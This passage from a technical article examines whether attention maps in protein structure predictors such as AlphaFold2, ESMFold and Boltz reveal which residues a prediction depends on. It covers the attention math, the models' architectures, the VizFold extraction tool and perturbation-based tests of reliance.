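# Whether attention weights show which residues a protein structure predictor relies on

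## Proteins, attention weights and what an explanation must show

Protein structure prediction means computing a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino-acid sequence. The best-known programs are AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, and ESMFold, from Meta. Both are neural networks that consist largely of attention layers, which pass information between any two positions in the sequence. To do this, an attention layer computes a weight for every pair of positions. Anyone who can run the model can plot these weights as a grid, with brighter cells for larger weights. Researchers often take the bright cells to mark the amino acids that determined the prediction. Whether they do depends on how the network uses the weights, not on whether the bright cells make biological sense.

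### Residues, contacts and alignments

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty standard kinds. A residue is one amino acid at one position in the chain, so lysine 48 is the lysine at position 48. Most chains fold up, with some stretches coiling into helices and others lining up side by side as strands. The overall arrangement of helices and strands is the protein's fold. Structure can be predicted from sequence because, to a good approximation, the sequence determines the fold. *Amino acid impact factor* states the strict version, Anfinsen's dogma, which holds that the sequence uniquely determines the native structure.

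Two residues are in contact when they lie close together in the folded protein, usually within 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The cutoff is a convention, and *Machine learning approaches for interpretable antibody property prediction using structural data* (Michalewicz, Barahona and Bravi, 2025) gives 8 to 10 ångströms as the typical range. Contacts matter because a list of them nearly determines the protein's shape. The distances between all pairs of points fix their arrangement up to mirror image, as Lesk explains in *Not Enough Natural Data?* (2020). An incomplete and imprecise list of close pairs can also be enough when combined with the chemical rules that limit how atoms can be arranged.

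Evolution provides such a list. If a positively charged residue touches a negatively charged one, a mutation that removes the positive charge makes the protein less stable, and a second mutation at the partner position can restore its stability. Chaurasia and Dutheil (2022), in *The Structural Determinants of Intra-Protein Compensatory Substitutions*, searched 1,630 families of bacterial proteins for such compensating mutations. They found only a few in the history of a typical protein, but more than 51,000 positions were involved across all the families. Biologists look for these patterns by stacking related sequences in a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), so that matching positions share a column. A column that hardly varies suggests a residue with an important role, while two columns that vary together suggest a contact between their residues.

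The second inference needs care, because correlations spread. If residue B touches both A and C, then A and C may vary together without touching each other, as Marks, Colwell and colleagues (2011) point out in *3D Protein Structure Predicted from Sequence*. Their remedy is to stop scoring pairs one at a time and to fit a single probability model to the whole alignment:

$$P(A_1,\dots,A_L)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big\{\sum_{i<j}e_{ij}(A_i,A_j)+\sum_i h_i(A_i)\Big\}$$

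Here $A_i$ is the amino acid at position $i$, $h_i$ describes the preferences of that position alone, $e_{ij}$ is the direct coupling between two positions, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This model spreads its probability more evenly than any other model that reproduces the observed pair frequencies. The couplings A–B and B–C can account for the correlation between A and C, so the coupling A–C can stay near zero.

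Direct coupling identifies contacts much better than plain correlation does. Morcos, Pagnani and colleagues (2011), in *Direct-coupling analysis of residue co-evolution captures native contacts across many protein families*, tested both on a DNA-recognition domain of the bacterial protein Sigma-70. They found that 19 of the 20 pairs with the strongest direct coupling were contacts, compared with 13 of the 20 pairs with the strongest plain correlation. Over 131 families, 84% of the top 20 coupled pairs were contacts, excluding pairs less than five positions apart, which are close in any case. Marks and colleagues went on to compute whole folds for proteins from 15 families, with errors of 2.7 to 5.1 ångströms over at least three quarters of each protein. Neuwald and Altschul (2018), in *Statistical investigations of protein residue direct couplings*, later confirmed the link between couplings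 and contacts in thirty superfamilies.

So an alignment carries enough information to compute a fold, even without a transformer. AlphaFold takes an alignment as part of its input. ESMFold instead takes a single sequence and uses a protein language model, a network trained to predict hidden amino acids in a very large number of natural sequences.

Some coupled pairs that were not contacts within a solved chain may still reflect real interactions. In one bacterial protein, three of the top 20 pairs lay more than 10 ångströms apart within the chain. The protein works as a ring of seven copies, and all three pairs were contacts between neighbouring copies. In another, two coupled residues more than 14 ångströms apart in the same chain both belonged to the site that holds a manganese ion, where each reaches the ion together with a residue of the partner chain. In a third, seven of the top 20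 pairs were too far apart in one solved structure, but all 20 were contacts in the structure of a related protein. Grading an attention map against a single crystal structure involves the same ambiguity, because a high score on a distant pair may be an error or may reflect an interaction absent from that structure.

### How attention weights arise

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, a network for machine translation that relied on attention where earlier designs had read the sentence word by word. In a protein model, the network keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each residue and updates it layer by layer. From each vector an attention head computes three shorter ones by multiplying with matrices that it acquired in training: a query, a key and a value. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ depends on how well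 the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad z_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$$

The dot product $q_i\cdot k_j$ is the raw score, and $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that length. The exponential and the division by the sum make up the softmax function, which turns any row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output $z_i$ is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. In matrix form, for all positions at once, this is the formula that Vaswani and colleagues print:

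$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

In a toy example, a protein has three residues, lysine, glycine and glutamate, and a head has $d_k=4$, so the divisor is 2. The query for lysine is (2, 0, 2, 0), and the keys are (1, 0, 0, 0) for lysine, (0, 1, 0, 0) for glycine and (1, 0, 1, 0) for glutamate. The lysine row of the attention map is then as follows.

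| Residue | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lysine | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (1, 0) | (0.245, 0) |
| Glycine | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (0, 10) | (0, 0.900) |
| Glutamate | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (0.2, 0) | (0.133, 0) |

The exponentials add up to 11.107, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights. The head's output for the lysine is the sum of the last column, (0.378, 0.900). Most of that output comes from the glycine, which has the smallest weight but a value vector fifty times as long as the glutamate's. Someone with only the attention map would instead name the glutamate as the residue that affects the lysine most. The numbers are exaggerated for illustration, but the formula allows them.

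A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combines their outputs. A feedforward network then transforms each position's vector separately. Residual connections add each step's input to its output, so information can also move up the network without passing through attention. The encoder of Vaswani and colleagues had six such layers with eight heads each, so it produced 48 attention maps for a single input. AlphaFold's attention layers are variants of this scheme.

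After a few layers, the vector at position 40 contains information from many other residues, so a high weight on position 40 need not mean that residue 40 itself was important. A resemblance to some known binding site may well also turn up by chance, because each map for a protein of 300 residues has 90,000 cells and there are dozens of maps.

### Three questions about one map

Vaswani and colleagues already suggested that self-attention could, as a side benefit, make models more interpretable, since many of their model's attention heads appeared to follow the grammar of the sentences. A claim like this can mean several things, and it helps to distinguish them.

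To test whether the attention map correlates with the structure, a researcher takes a protein of known structure and counts how many of the high weights fall on contacts.

To find out whether the structure can be read from the attention map, a researcher trains a small second model, such as a regression over all heads at once, to predict contacts from the attention weights, then tries it on new proteins. The second model can succeed even if no single head looks like a contact map.

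Faithfulness concerns only whether the attention map marks the residues that the output depends on. To test this, researchers have to alter or hide residues and measure how far the predicted structure moves, because inspecting the map can't settle it.

The answers can differ completely. A head's attention map could match the contact map perfectly, so that the structure can be read from it, but if the network's next step multiplies the head's output by zero, deleting the head changes nothing. Another head could spread its weight evenly over the whole chain, giving a uniform map. That head still computes an average over all residues, and if later layers use the average to recognise, say, a membrane protein, the prediction may depend heavily on it.

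Biology provides another reason to expect attention weights to correlate with contacts even where the predictor doesn't rely on those weights. Contacts between residues leave traces throughout the sequence data, so a network trained on that data can pick up the pattern in many of its parts, including some that contribute little to the predicted structure.

### Faithful and plausible

The terms "faithful" and "plausible" come from research on language models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. For proteins, the explanation is usually an attribution, a list of scores for how much each residue contributed to the output. An attribution that highlights a well-known catalytic site is plausible. It is also faithful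 if the model's output depends more on the highlighted residues than on the others.

Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-looking explanation unrelated to how the model made the prediction. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) found unfaithful attention in an older, recurrent language model with an attention layer. On one of their tasks, the model classified sentences reasonably well, but its attention missed the words it relied on.

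Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines apply to protein work. The first is that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could judge an explanation's accuracy would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The second is that these tests should not use labels that humans provide as the right answer, because a good method should explain wrong predictions as well as correct ones. Known binding sites and contacts from crystal structures are such labels. If AlphaFold predicts a wrong fold, a faithful attribution highlights the residues that caused the error, and a comparison with the true contacts would count that against the attribution.

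One can test a heat-map by erasing parts of the input. Erasing the parts the map ranks highest should change the output, and erasing the lowest-ranked parts should leave it much the same. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this reasoning assumes the parts contribute independently, an assumption they report without endorsing. Proteins look like a hard case for this assumption because the evidence for a contact lies in how two positions vary together, and a list with one number per residue cannot show that two residues matter only as a pair.

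They also argue for asking how faithful an explanation method is for a given model and kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful. Any explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic will always find inputs on which it fails. A good result for ESMFold on one protein family therefore does not show that the method is faithful for AlphaFold, and a single counterexample does not rule out attention maps in general.

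### Who reads attention maps, and why

*Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (Hunklinger and Ferruz, 2025) surveys how protein researchers use explanation methods. The preprint became a perspective in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. It groups the methods by whether their information comes from the training sequences, the input, the model's components, or pairs of inputs and outputs. Hunklinger and Ferruz say that attention weights, which belong to the model's components, are popular because they are easy to inspect.

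The survey also distinguishes five roles that an explanation can play. An "Evaluator" is used to check whether a model has learned a pattern that biologists already know, and a "Multitasker" to apply such a pattern to proteins without annotations. An "Engineer" is used to shrink or redesign the model, a "Coach" to steer its output, and a "Teacher" to discover new biology. Only the Evaluator role is in wide use. In one of the survey's examples, a predictor of T-cell receptor binding, the residues with high attention overlapped with hydrogen bonds. In another, researchers used attention between distant residues to predict allosteric sites, where a binding molecule changes the protein's activity elsewhere. For contacts between proteins and small molecules, however, attention scores alone were not good enough, and the researchers had to train the attention directly.

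Hunklinger and Ferruz caution that even when attention maps reflect real interactions, the model may not use this information for its prediction ("correlation does not imply use"). They recommend checking attention analyses against experiments that perturb the input. They also warn of confirmation bias in the Evaluator role, where researchers look for what they expect to find.

How much the caution matters depends on what the reader wants from the map. A biologist looking for binding sites can use attention as a detector. If it finds the known sites in proteins that were not used to set it up, it is useful whether or not it shows which residues the predictor relies on.

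Choosing mutations is riskier. Anyone who changes residue 87 because the model attends to it assumes that the prediction depends on that residue, and that the real protein does too. Michalewicz and colleagues value interpretable antibody models because such models can highlight the regions and interactions that explain a prediction, and so offer insight into mechanism. MIT News reported a similar motive in August 2025 for studying the features that protein language models use, since knowing them could help researchers pick the right model for a task and speed up the search for drugs and vaccine targets. Neither benefit follows if the highlighted features are present in the model but play no part in its output.

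Anyone asking whether a predictor has learned biology or memorised structures needs a faithful explanation. A network could recognise a protein family from a few telltale residues and reproduce a fold from its training data. Its attention maps might still show many true contacts, because the memorised fold contains them. Hunklinger and Ferruz recall a parallel from computer vision, where a tag in the corner of an image influenced a classifier more than the image's content did. A test that scored explanations on whether they highlighted the content would have missed the tag's influence.

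## Where attention sits in AlphaFold, ESMFold and related models

AlphaFold2, the 2021 version of AlphaFold, contains four kinds of attention, and only two of them connect one residue to another. Of the other two, column attention connects sequences and triangle attention connects pairs of residues, so a high weight in either can't be read as one residue's influence on another. The residue-to-residue weights depend partly on a separate array of information about residue pairs. A good deal of information also travels between residues without passing through attention.

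### From alignment to coordinates

The 191-residue chain 6KWC from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of solved structures, can serve as the example. VizFold, a project that draws the attention maps of structure predictors, uses it in its demonstrations.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network made of a trunk of 48 "Evoformer" blocks and a structure module that places the atoms. The network takes the protein's sequence, an alignment of related sequences and, if available, solved structures of a few related proteins as templates, and builds two arrays from them. The MSA representation has a vector $m_{si}$ for every sequence $s$ and position $i$, so a protein of 191 residues with an alignment of 512 sequences has 512 × 191 vectors. The pair representation has a vector $z_{ij}$ for every pair of residues,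 which gives 36,481 vectors for the same protein. *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* (2024), a review, describes the pair representation as a generalised contact map with a vector in each cell.

The pair representation initially holds little information. *The Annotated AlphaFold2* (Hayduk, 2026) shows with runnable code that each $z_{ij}$ begins as the sum of three terms: one for the amino acid at $i$, one for the amino acid at $j$, and one for their separation along the chain, capped at 32 positions. Two smaller stacks with their own attention layers then add information from the templates and from the sequences left out of the main alignment.

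Each Evoformer block first updates the MSA representation with row attention, column attention and a transition layer. It then passes information from the MSA representation to the pair representation through an operation called the outer product mean, and refines the pair representation with triangle multiplication, triangle attention and a second transition layer. According to *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine*, the 48 blocks have separate weights, whereas the eight blocks of the structure module share one set. Head 2 in block 10 therefore has no particular relation to head 2 in block 40.

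After the last block, only the pair representation and the first row of the MSA representation, which belongs to the protein's own sequence, go on to the structure module. This module starts with all residues at the same point and in the same orientation, then moves them into place over eight rounds. The network then feeds its results back in as additional input and runs again, which is called recycling.

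OpenFold is an open-source reimplementation of AlphaFold2 that can load AlphaFold2's trained weights, as Hayes and Krishnan (2025) did in *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*. Attention maps from such a run are, for practical purposes, AlphaFold2's.

### What the two ends of a weight stand for

Row attention works within one sequence at a time. For sequence $s$, the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

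$$a_{sij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_{si}\cdot k_{sj}}{\sqrt{c}}+b_{ij}\right),\qquad o_{si}=g_{si}\odot\sum_j a_{sij}v_{sj}$$

Each head has its own version of these quantities. The first term is the usual match between query and key, which both have length $c$. The head computes the pair bias $b_{ij}$, a single number, from $z_{ij}$. The gate $g_{si}$ is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means that the head multiplies its output by the gate entry by entry. Each weight connects two residues, which belong to the protein under study only when $s$ is the first row. In the other 511 rows they belong to a related protein, and only the alignment links them to positions in 6KWC.

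Column attention stays at one position and runs across the alignment:

$$a_{sti}=\mathrm{softmax}_t\left(\frac{q_{si}\cdot k_{ti}}{\sqrt{c}}\right)$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are sequences. A high weight at position 47, for example, means that one protein's vector at that position takes much of its update from a particular relative. The rows and columns of the attention map are therefore sequences, not residues. Column attention has a gate but no pair bias.

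The terms "row attention" and "column attention" are easy to mix up. Hayes and Krishnan describe row attention as combining information across related sequences and column attention as relating residues along each sequence, which reverses the definitions of Jumper and colleagues. OpenFold's documentation matches its row and column modules to Algorithms 7 and 8 in the AlphaFold2 supplement, which use Jumper and colleagues' definitions.

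Triangle attention operates on the pair representation, so both ends of a weight are pairs. In the version that Jumper and colleagues call attention around the starting node, the two pairs share their first residue:

$$a_{ijr}=\mathrm{softmax}_r\left(\frac{q_{ij}\cdot k_{ir}}{\sqrt{c}}+b_{jr}\right)$$

The pair $(i,j)$ collects information from all pairs $(i,r)$, with a bias from the pair $(j,r)$, which closes the triangle. A second version, around the ending node, does the same for pairs that share their last residue. Jumper and colleagues chose triangles because the distances in a real structure have to fit together. If residues 18 and 95 are 40 ångströms apart, and residues 40 and 95 are 5 apart, then residues 18 and 40 must be at least 35 ångströms apart. The pair (18, 95) could therefore get a high weight in the update of (18, 40) because its residues are far apart. Someone who looked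 for contacts among the high weights would count this pair as an error.

The fourth kind, invariant point attention, belongs to the structure module and again connects residues. The documentation of a reimplementation, MindSpore's *mindsponge.cell.InvariantPointAttention*, gives its weights in this form:

$$a_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\Big(w\big(c_1\,q_i\cdot k_j+b_{ij}-c_2\textstyle\sum\lVert T_i\circ q'_i-T_j\circ k'_j\rVert^2\big)\Big)$$

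The first two terms also appear in row attention. In the third, each residue has a few query points $q'_i$ and key points $k'_i$ in its own coordinate system, and $T_i$, the residue's current position and orientation, places them in space. The weight shrinks as the squared distance between the points of $i$ and $j$ grows. Jumper and colleagues note that this strongly biases the attention toward nearby residues. Once the residues have moved apart, some of the resemblance between these attention maps and the contact map therefore comes from the formula itself, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the network has learned anything.

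Invariant point attention applies the same weights to the residues' value vectors, a set of value points in space and the pair vectors $z_{ij}$, so its output is more than a weighted sum of value vectors. Jumper and colleagues describe the weighted sum of pair vectors, together with the pair bias, as the main way the pair representation controls the structure. A high weight on residue 95 therefore also brings in the corresponding pair vector, which may contain information from residues anywhere in the chain.

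AlphaFold2 has eight heads in each row and column attention layer, four in each triangle attention layer and twelve in invariant point attention. For 6KWC with 512 aligned sequences, one pass through the main network gives these numbers:

| Attention | Each weight connects | Heads in total | Separate tables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row | Two residues of one sequence | 384 | 196,608 (one per head and sequence) |
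| Column | Two sequences at one position | 384 | 73,344 (one per head and position) |
| Triangle, both versions | Two pairs that share a residue | 384 | 73,344 (one per head and shared residue) |
| Invariant point | Two residues | 96 | 96 |

Only 480 of these 343,392 tables show attention between residues in the protein itself: the first-row tables of the 384 row heads and the 96 tables from the structure module. Four passes through the network bring the total number of tables to about 1.4 million. Jumper and colleagues also trained five versions of the network, each with its own tables, and kept the prediction with the highest confidence. With so many tables, it is even more likely that one will resemble a known binding site by chance.

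### Pair bias and gates

The pair bias can determine an attention weight regardless of what the queries and keys contribute. In the earlier toy example, a lysine had scores of 1 for itself, 0 for a glycine and 2 for a glutamate, and the glycine got a weight of 0.090. Adding a pair bias of 5 to the glycine's score changes the scores to 1, 5 and 2 and raises the glycine's weight to 0.936, although its key still has a dot product of 0 with the lysine's query. A bias of $b$ multiplies the exponential of a score by $e^b$, which is about 148 for a bias of 5.

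The bias has no sequence index, so all 512 rows of the alignment receive the same bias. Hayduk points out that this bias is also the only way the pair representation affects the MSA representation within a block. A row map therefore combines the match between two residue vectors with the information about the pair that the network has already computed.

In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) measured how well the bias values alone, in each block of ESMFold, separated residue pairs within 8 ångströms from all others. The middle and late blocks separated them cleanly, with positive bias concentrated on the contacts. They found the same in OpenFold and in Boltz-1, a more recent predictor. Late attention maps in these models should therefore resemble the contact map even if the queries and keys contribute little. The structure need not depend on this attention layer,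 though, since Hayes and Krishnan could bypass row attention in every block of OpenFold with only minor losses for most proteins. Saving the query-key term and the bias separately, before the softmax, would at least show which one produced a high attention weight.

The head computes the gate from the receiving residue's vector and applies it after the attention weights, so no attention map shows it. If the gate for the lysine is 0.01 in every entry, the head's output there shrinks by 99%, but the lysine's row in the map doesn't change. Gate values can differ between entries, so a head may pass on one kind of information about the glycine and suppress another.

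It is less clear how much the gates contribute to accuracy. Hayduk writes that AlphaFold2's ablations, which remove parts of the network, show a real loss of accuracy without the gates. But the ablation that Hayes and Krishnan quote removed triangles, biasing and gating together, so it cannot show the effect of removing the gates alone.

### Routes outside attention

The outer product mean brings the evidence of covariation into the pair representation without any attention weight between the two residues:

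$$z_{ij}\leftarrow z_{ij}+\mathrm{Linear}\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} x_{si}\otimes y_{sj}\right)$$

The vectors $x$ and $y$ are two learned projections of the MSA representation, and $S$ is the number of sequences. The outer product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. If one entry of each vector encodes charge as +1 or −1, and two positions always have opposite charges, the product of those entries is −1 in every sequence, and so is the average. If the charges vary independently and both signs are equally common, the products tend to cancel. If the vectors encoded only which amino acid is present, the average would be the table of pair frequencies that direct coupling analysis starts from.

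Row maps can therefore miss covariation that the network detects. The network can detect that residues 30 and 120 covary, and write this into $z_{30,120}$, even if every row-attention head gives that pair a weight near zero. AlphaFold2 repeats this operation in all 48 blocks, which Jumper and colleagues contrast with earlier work that applied it only once.

Triangle multiplication then spreads information within the pair representation. In the "outgoing" version,

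$$z_{ij}\leftarrow z_{ij}+g_{ij}\odot\mathrm{Linear}\left(\sum_r x_{ir}\odot y_{jr}\right)$$

where $x$ and $y$ are now projections of pair vectors. Every third residue $r$ contributes to the update of every pair, again with no softmax and so no map. The "incoming" version uses the pairs $(r,i)$ and $(r,j)$ instead. Jumper and colleagues developed triangle multiplication as a cheaper and more symmetric replacement for triangle attention, and found that networks with either one alone produced very accurate structures, though the two together did better. A network of this type can thus do its geometric reasoning without any triangle attention to inspect.

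Each transition layer is a small feedforward network that processes every cell of the array separately, so it doesn't move information between positions. It widens a cell's vector fourfold, sets negative entries to zero and shrinks the vector again. This can still discard or transform the information an attention head has brought in. Hayes and Krishnan found that skipping the transition layers did far more damage than skipping row attention.

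The supplement to Jumper and colleagues' paper describes a recycling step that prepares the outputs of both the Evoformer and the structure module for the next pass. From the second pass on, the attention weights therefore depend on a structure the network has already predicted. A contact in an attention map from the fourth pass may be more a result of the prediction than a cause of it.

This can also happen within the first pass. Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 blocks while keeping the main network fixed, which gave them 192 intermediate structures over four passes. Both domains of the protein LmrP reached their correct structure within the first few blocks, and only the packing between them took longer. The predicted structure of Orf8, a SARS-CoV-2 protein, changed several times and needed almost the full depth of the network. An attention map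 from block 48 comes from a late stage for both proteins, but LmrP's two domains had reached their folds long before that block.

### AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2

AlphaFold 3 (2024) also predicts the structures of nucleic acids and small molecules. It still has a pair representation, but it uses much less computation on the alignment. Boltz-1 and Boltz-2 are open-source predictors with a similar design. These models have a short MSA module followed by a longer trunk called the Pairformer.

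The MSA module has no column attention, and it replaces row attention with an average that the pair representation weights:

$$w_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j(b_{ij}),\qquad o_{si}=g_{si}\odot\sum_j w_{ij}v_{sj}$$

This is the row-attention formula without queries and keys, so the bias alone sets the weights, and every sequence in the alignment uses the same weights. A residue-by-residue heat-map of $w_{ij}$ would display a projection of the pair representation, though it would look like any other attention map.

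The Pairformer keeps triangle multiplication and triangle attention but replaces the alignment with a single vector per residue, which it updates by attention with pair bias. Lu and colleagues point out that in Boltz-1 the pair representation influences the residue vectors, but the residue vectors do not update the pair representation once the MSA module has finished. The information that the pair-biased attention collects can therefore reach the structure only through the residue vectors, whereas in AlphaFold2 the outer product mean in the same block could pass it to the pair representation.

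Triangle attention takes a lot of compute because it calculates a weight for every triple of residues, nearly 7 million per head for 6KWC. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need for Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2026) identifies it as a major bottleneck in AlphaFold 3-style models and presents Pairmixer, a trunk without triangle attention. A model that uses Pairmixer therefore has no triangle attention maps to examine.

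The last stage changed most in AlphaFold 3, where a diffusion module replaces invariant point attention. The module starts from random atom positions and removes the noise over many steps. Its attention layers run again at every step, so their maps depend on the random start as well as on the protein. Some positions in these maps may not be residues, because AlphaFold 3 treats each atom of a small molecule as a separate position.

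### ESMFold

ESMFold's protein language model, ESM-2, converts the sequence into one vector per residue. A folding trunk of 48 blocks and a structure module then use these vectors to predict the structure. The trunk resembles an Evoformer reduced to a single sequence. Triangle multiplication and triangle attention update its pair representation, which biases its sequence attention. The trunk has no column attention because there are no other sequences to attend to.

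In each block, ESMFold also writes from the residue vectors into the pair representation. Lu and colleagues give the new pair features as

$$\phi_{ij}=\left[\,x_i\odot y_j\,;\;x_i-y_j\,\right]$$

which is a product and a difference of two projected residue vectors, placed side by side. There is nothing to average over, since the network sees only one sequence. What ESMFold has of covariation comes from the language model.

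ESMFold's language model, ESM-2, has 36 layers with 40 attention heads each, and people usually plot the attention maps from these heads when they study ESMFold. The folding trunk does not receive these maps. According to Lu and colleagues, it receives the language model's residue vectors, and its pair representation starts from learned encodings of position. A head in ESM-2 may link residues 30 and 120 with a weight of 0.9, but this weight affects the predicted structure only by changing the residue vectors, and the trunk has to recompute the relationship between the two residues from those vectors.

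### Extracting maps with VizFold

VizFold began with OpenFold. Its demonstration, *attention-viz-demo*, runs a prediction from a ready-made alignment and saves the highest attention scores of each layer and head to text files. It then draws them as arcs above the sequence or as lines on the predicted structure, with thicker lines for higher scores. It covers row attention and triangle attention around the starting node. The examples for 6KWC come from layer 47, the last block, since numbering starts at zero.

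Some of the project's later runs draw lines for only the top fifty attention scores, about 0.14% of the 36,481 cells in a row map for 6KWC. A head that spreads its attention almost evenly still produces fifty lines, although thin ones, so the picture doesn't show its broad average over the chain.

The triangle plots are also easy to misread. The demonstration fixes residue 18 and describes the result as attention from that residue to the others. But under the formula for triangle attention, fixing the shared residue leaves a table of weights over the other two. An arc from residue 40 to residue 95 would therefore mean that the pair (18, 40) attends to the pair (18, 95), a relationship among three residues.

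*A Composable and Modular Framework for Protein Structure Prediction on HPC* (Vennamreddy, Virani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project extended its attention extraction to ESMFold and Boltz-2. The project uses hooks, small functions that copy a layer's intermediate results during a run without changing the network's weights. ESMFold's standard code discards the attention weights after use, so the project attaches the hook to an inner module and makes that module return them. For the structure module, the project wrapped the softmax function. A different tool, the Conformational Attention Analysis Tool (CAAT), uses AlphaFold's attention to study mutations.

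For one protein, VizFold can export 1,440 attention maps from ESMFold's language model and 96 from its structure module. The exports include none from the 48 blocks of the folding trunk, the part where Lu and colleagues' interventions had the most influence on the fold. The files containing the language model's maps have "msa_row" in their names so that they work with the existing drawing software, although ESMFold doesn't use a multiple sequence alignment.

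VizFold also trims these maps to remove the markers that the language model adds at each end of the sequence, which reduces a map for $N$ residues from $N+2$ rows and columns to $N$. The remaining weights in a row add up to less than one if some of the residue's attention was on the markers. If most of its attention was on a marker, the residue wrongly appears to attend weakly to everything.

The values VizFold exports for Boltz-2 may not be attention weights. VizFold uses hooks to try to capture the triangle attention weights, but this can fail because Boltz-2's internal code varies between releases. VizFold then measures the length of the vector that triangle attention outputs for each residue pair and rescales these lengths to between 0 and 1. Vennamreddy and colleagues call this a proxy, not an attention distribution. The proxy has no separate heads, so VizFold can copy it into several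 head slots to keep the drawing software working. A reader may then mistake four identical panels for four heads with the same attention pattern.

Vennamreddy and colleagues recorded the proxy in their demonstration on Boltz-2. The arcs were diffuse in early layers and concentrated on fewer residue pairs in deeper ones, which the researchers consider consistent with a gradual refinement of the geometry. They may be right, but the arcs measure how strongly triangle attention changed each pair, not which pairs it drew on, and the run used an empty alignment.

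## How to measure which residues a structure predictor relies on

To find out whether an arc in a VizFold plot marks a residue that the prediction depends on, researchers need to measure reliance, which is how much the model's output changes when they alter or remove the information at that residue. They can then check whether an attribution gives its highest scores to the residues with the highest reliance. Reliance depends on which output the researchers measure, how they alter the residue and what they do with the alignment, so a residue that hardly matters in one test can matter a lot in another.

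### Which output to watch

The usual choice is the whole fold. Researchers predict the structure with and without the alteration and compare the two predictions by TM-score:

$$\mathrm{TM}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{1}{1+(d_i/d_0)^2},\qquad d_0=1.24\,\sqrt[3]{L-15}-1.8$$

$L$ is the number of residues, and $d_i$ is the distance between the two predicted positions of residue $i$ after superimposing the structures. For the 191 residues of 6KWC, $d_0$ is about 5.1 ångströms. If every $d_i$ were 5.1 ångströms, the score would be 0.5, the usual threshold for saying two structures have the same fold. If one residue moved by 1 ångström and the rest stayed in place, the score would fall by only 0.0002. Even if that residue moved far outside the protein, the score would fall by only 1/191, or about 0.005. TM-score therefore changes noticeably only when an alteration shifts much of the chain.

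The comparison should use the model's own unaltered prediction, not the crystal structure, so that errors in the original prediction don't count as reliance.

Local geometry is far more sensitive. McBride, Polev and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaFold2 can predict single-mutation effects on structure and phenotype*, measured what they call effective strain:

$$S_i=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j}\frac{\lVert r_{ij}-r'_{ij}\rVert}{\lVert r_{ij}\rVert}$$

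Here $r_{ij}$ is the vector from residue $i$ to one of its $n_i$ neighbours within 13 ångströms, and $r'_{ij}$ is the same vector in the second structure, after rotating the two neighbourhoods to align them. A residue that moves by 1 ångström relative to neighbours 10 ångströms away has a strain of 0.1. Over a chain of 191 residues, the same movement gives a root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), the standard average of atomic displacements, of about 0.07 ångströms. McBride and colleagues found that AlphaFold2's repeat predictions of one sequence already differ by an RMSD of 0.11 ångströms, so RMSD would not distinguish the movement from this variation. The strain between repeats was about 0.005, a twentieth of the strain the movement produces.

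AlphaFold2 responds to single mutations when the output is measured as strain. McBride and colleagues took 3,901 experimental structures, paired those that differed by one to three mutations, and found that predicted and measured strain were correlated. They also predicted the structures of about 8,000 variants of a fluorescent protein. Strain at residue 65, which binds the light-emitting group, had a correlation of −0.93 with blue fluorescence, although none of the variants had a mutation there. RMSD showed no consistent correlation of this kind. The comparison with experimental structures is the weaker evidence, because AlphaFold2 trained on most of them. In only 211 of the 17,813 pairs, both structures came from after the training cutoff.

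A researcher can also track a single contact, for example by measuring the predicted distance between residues 30 and 120. This is better than TM-score for testing one arc on an attention map, because the overall fold may stay the same even if that contact is lost.

AlphaFold's confidence scores are convenient because they are single numbers and come with every prediction. But they are a separate output from the structure, and an alteration can lower the confidence without moving the structure. McBride and colleagues tested AlphaFold2's per-residue confidence, pLDDT, on 147 small designed domains, 40 of which fold in the laboratory. The average pLDDT could not separate those 40 from the rest.

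### How to alter a residue

Substitution replaces one amino acid with another, as a real mutation would. The result depends on the replacement. Changing a leucine to an isoleucine removes little information, whereas changing it to an aspartate adds a charge that the model may respond to. One remedy is to average the effects of all 19 alternatives. The categorical Jacobian similarly records how every substitution changes a language model's predictions at every other position.

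Masking replaces the residue with a symbol for "unknown" or "hidden". It keeps the chain's length and adds no new chemistry, so it comes closest to removing only information. Deleting the residue also makes the residues on either side neighbours and moves every later residue up by one position. This changes the sequence separations that AlphaFold2 uses to initialise its pair representation, so a large effect may come from the shift rather than the loss of the residue.

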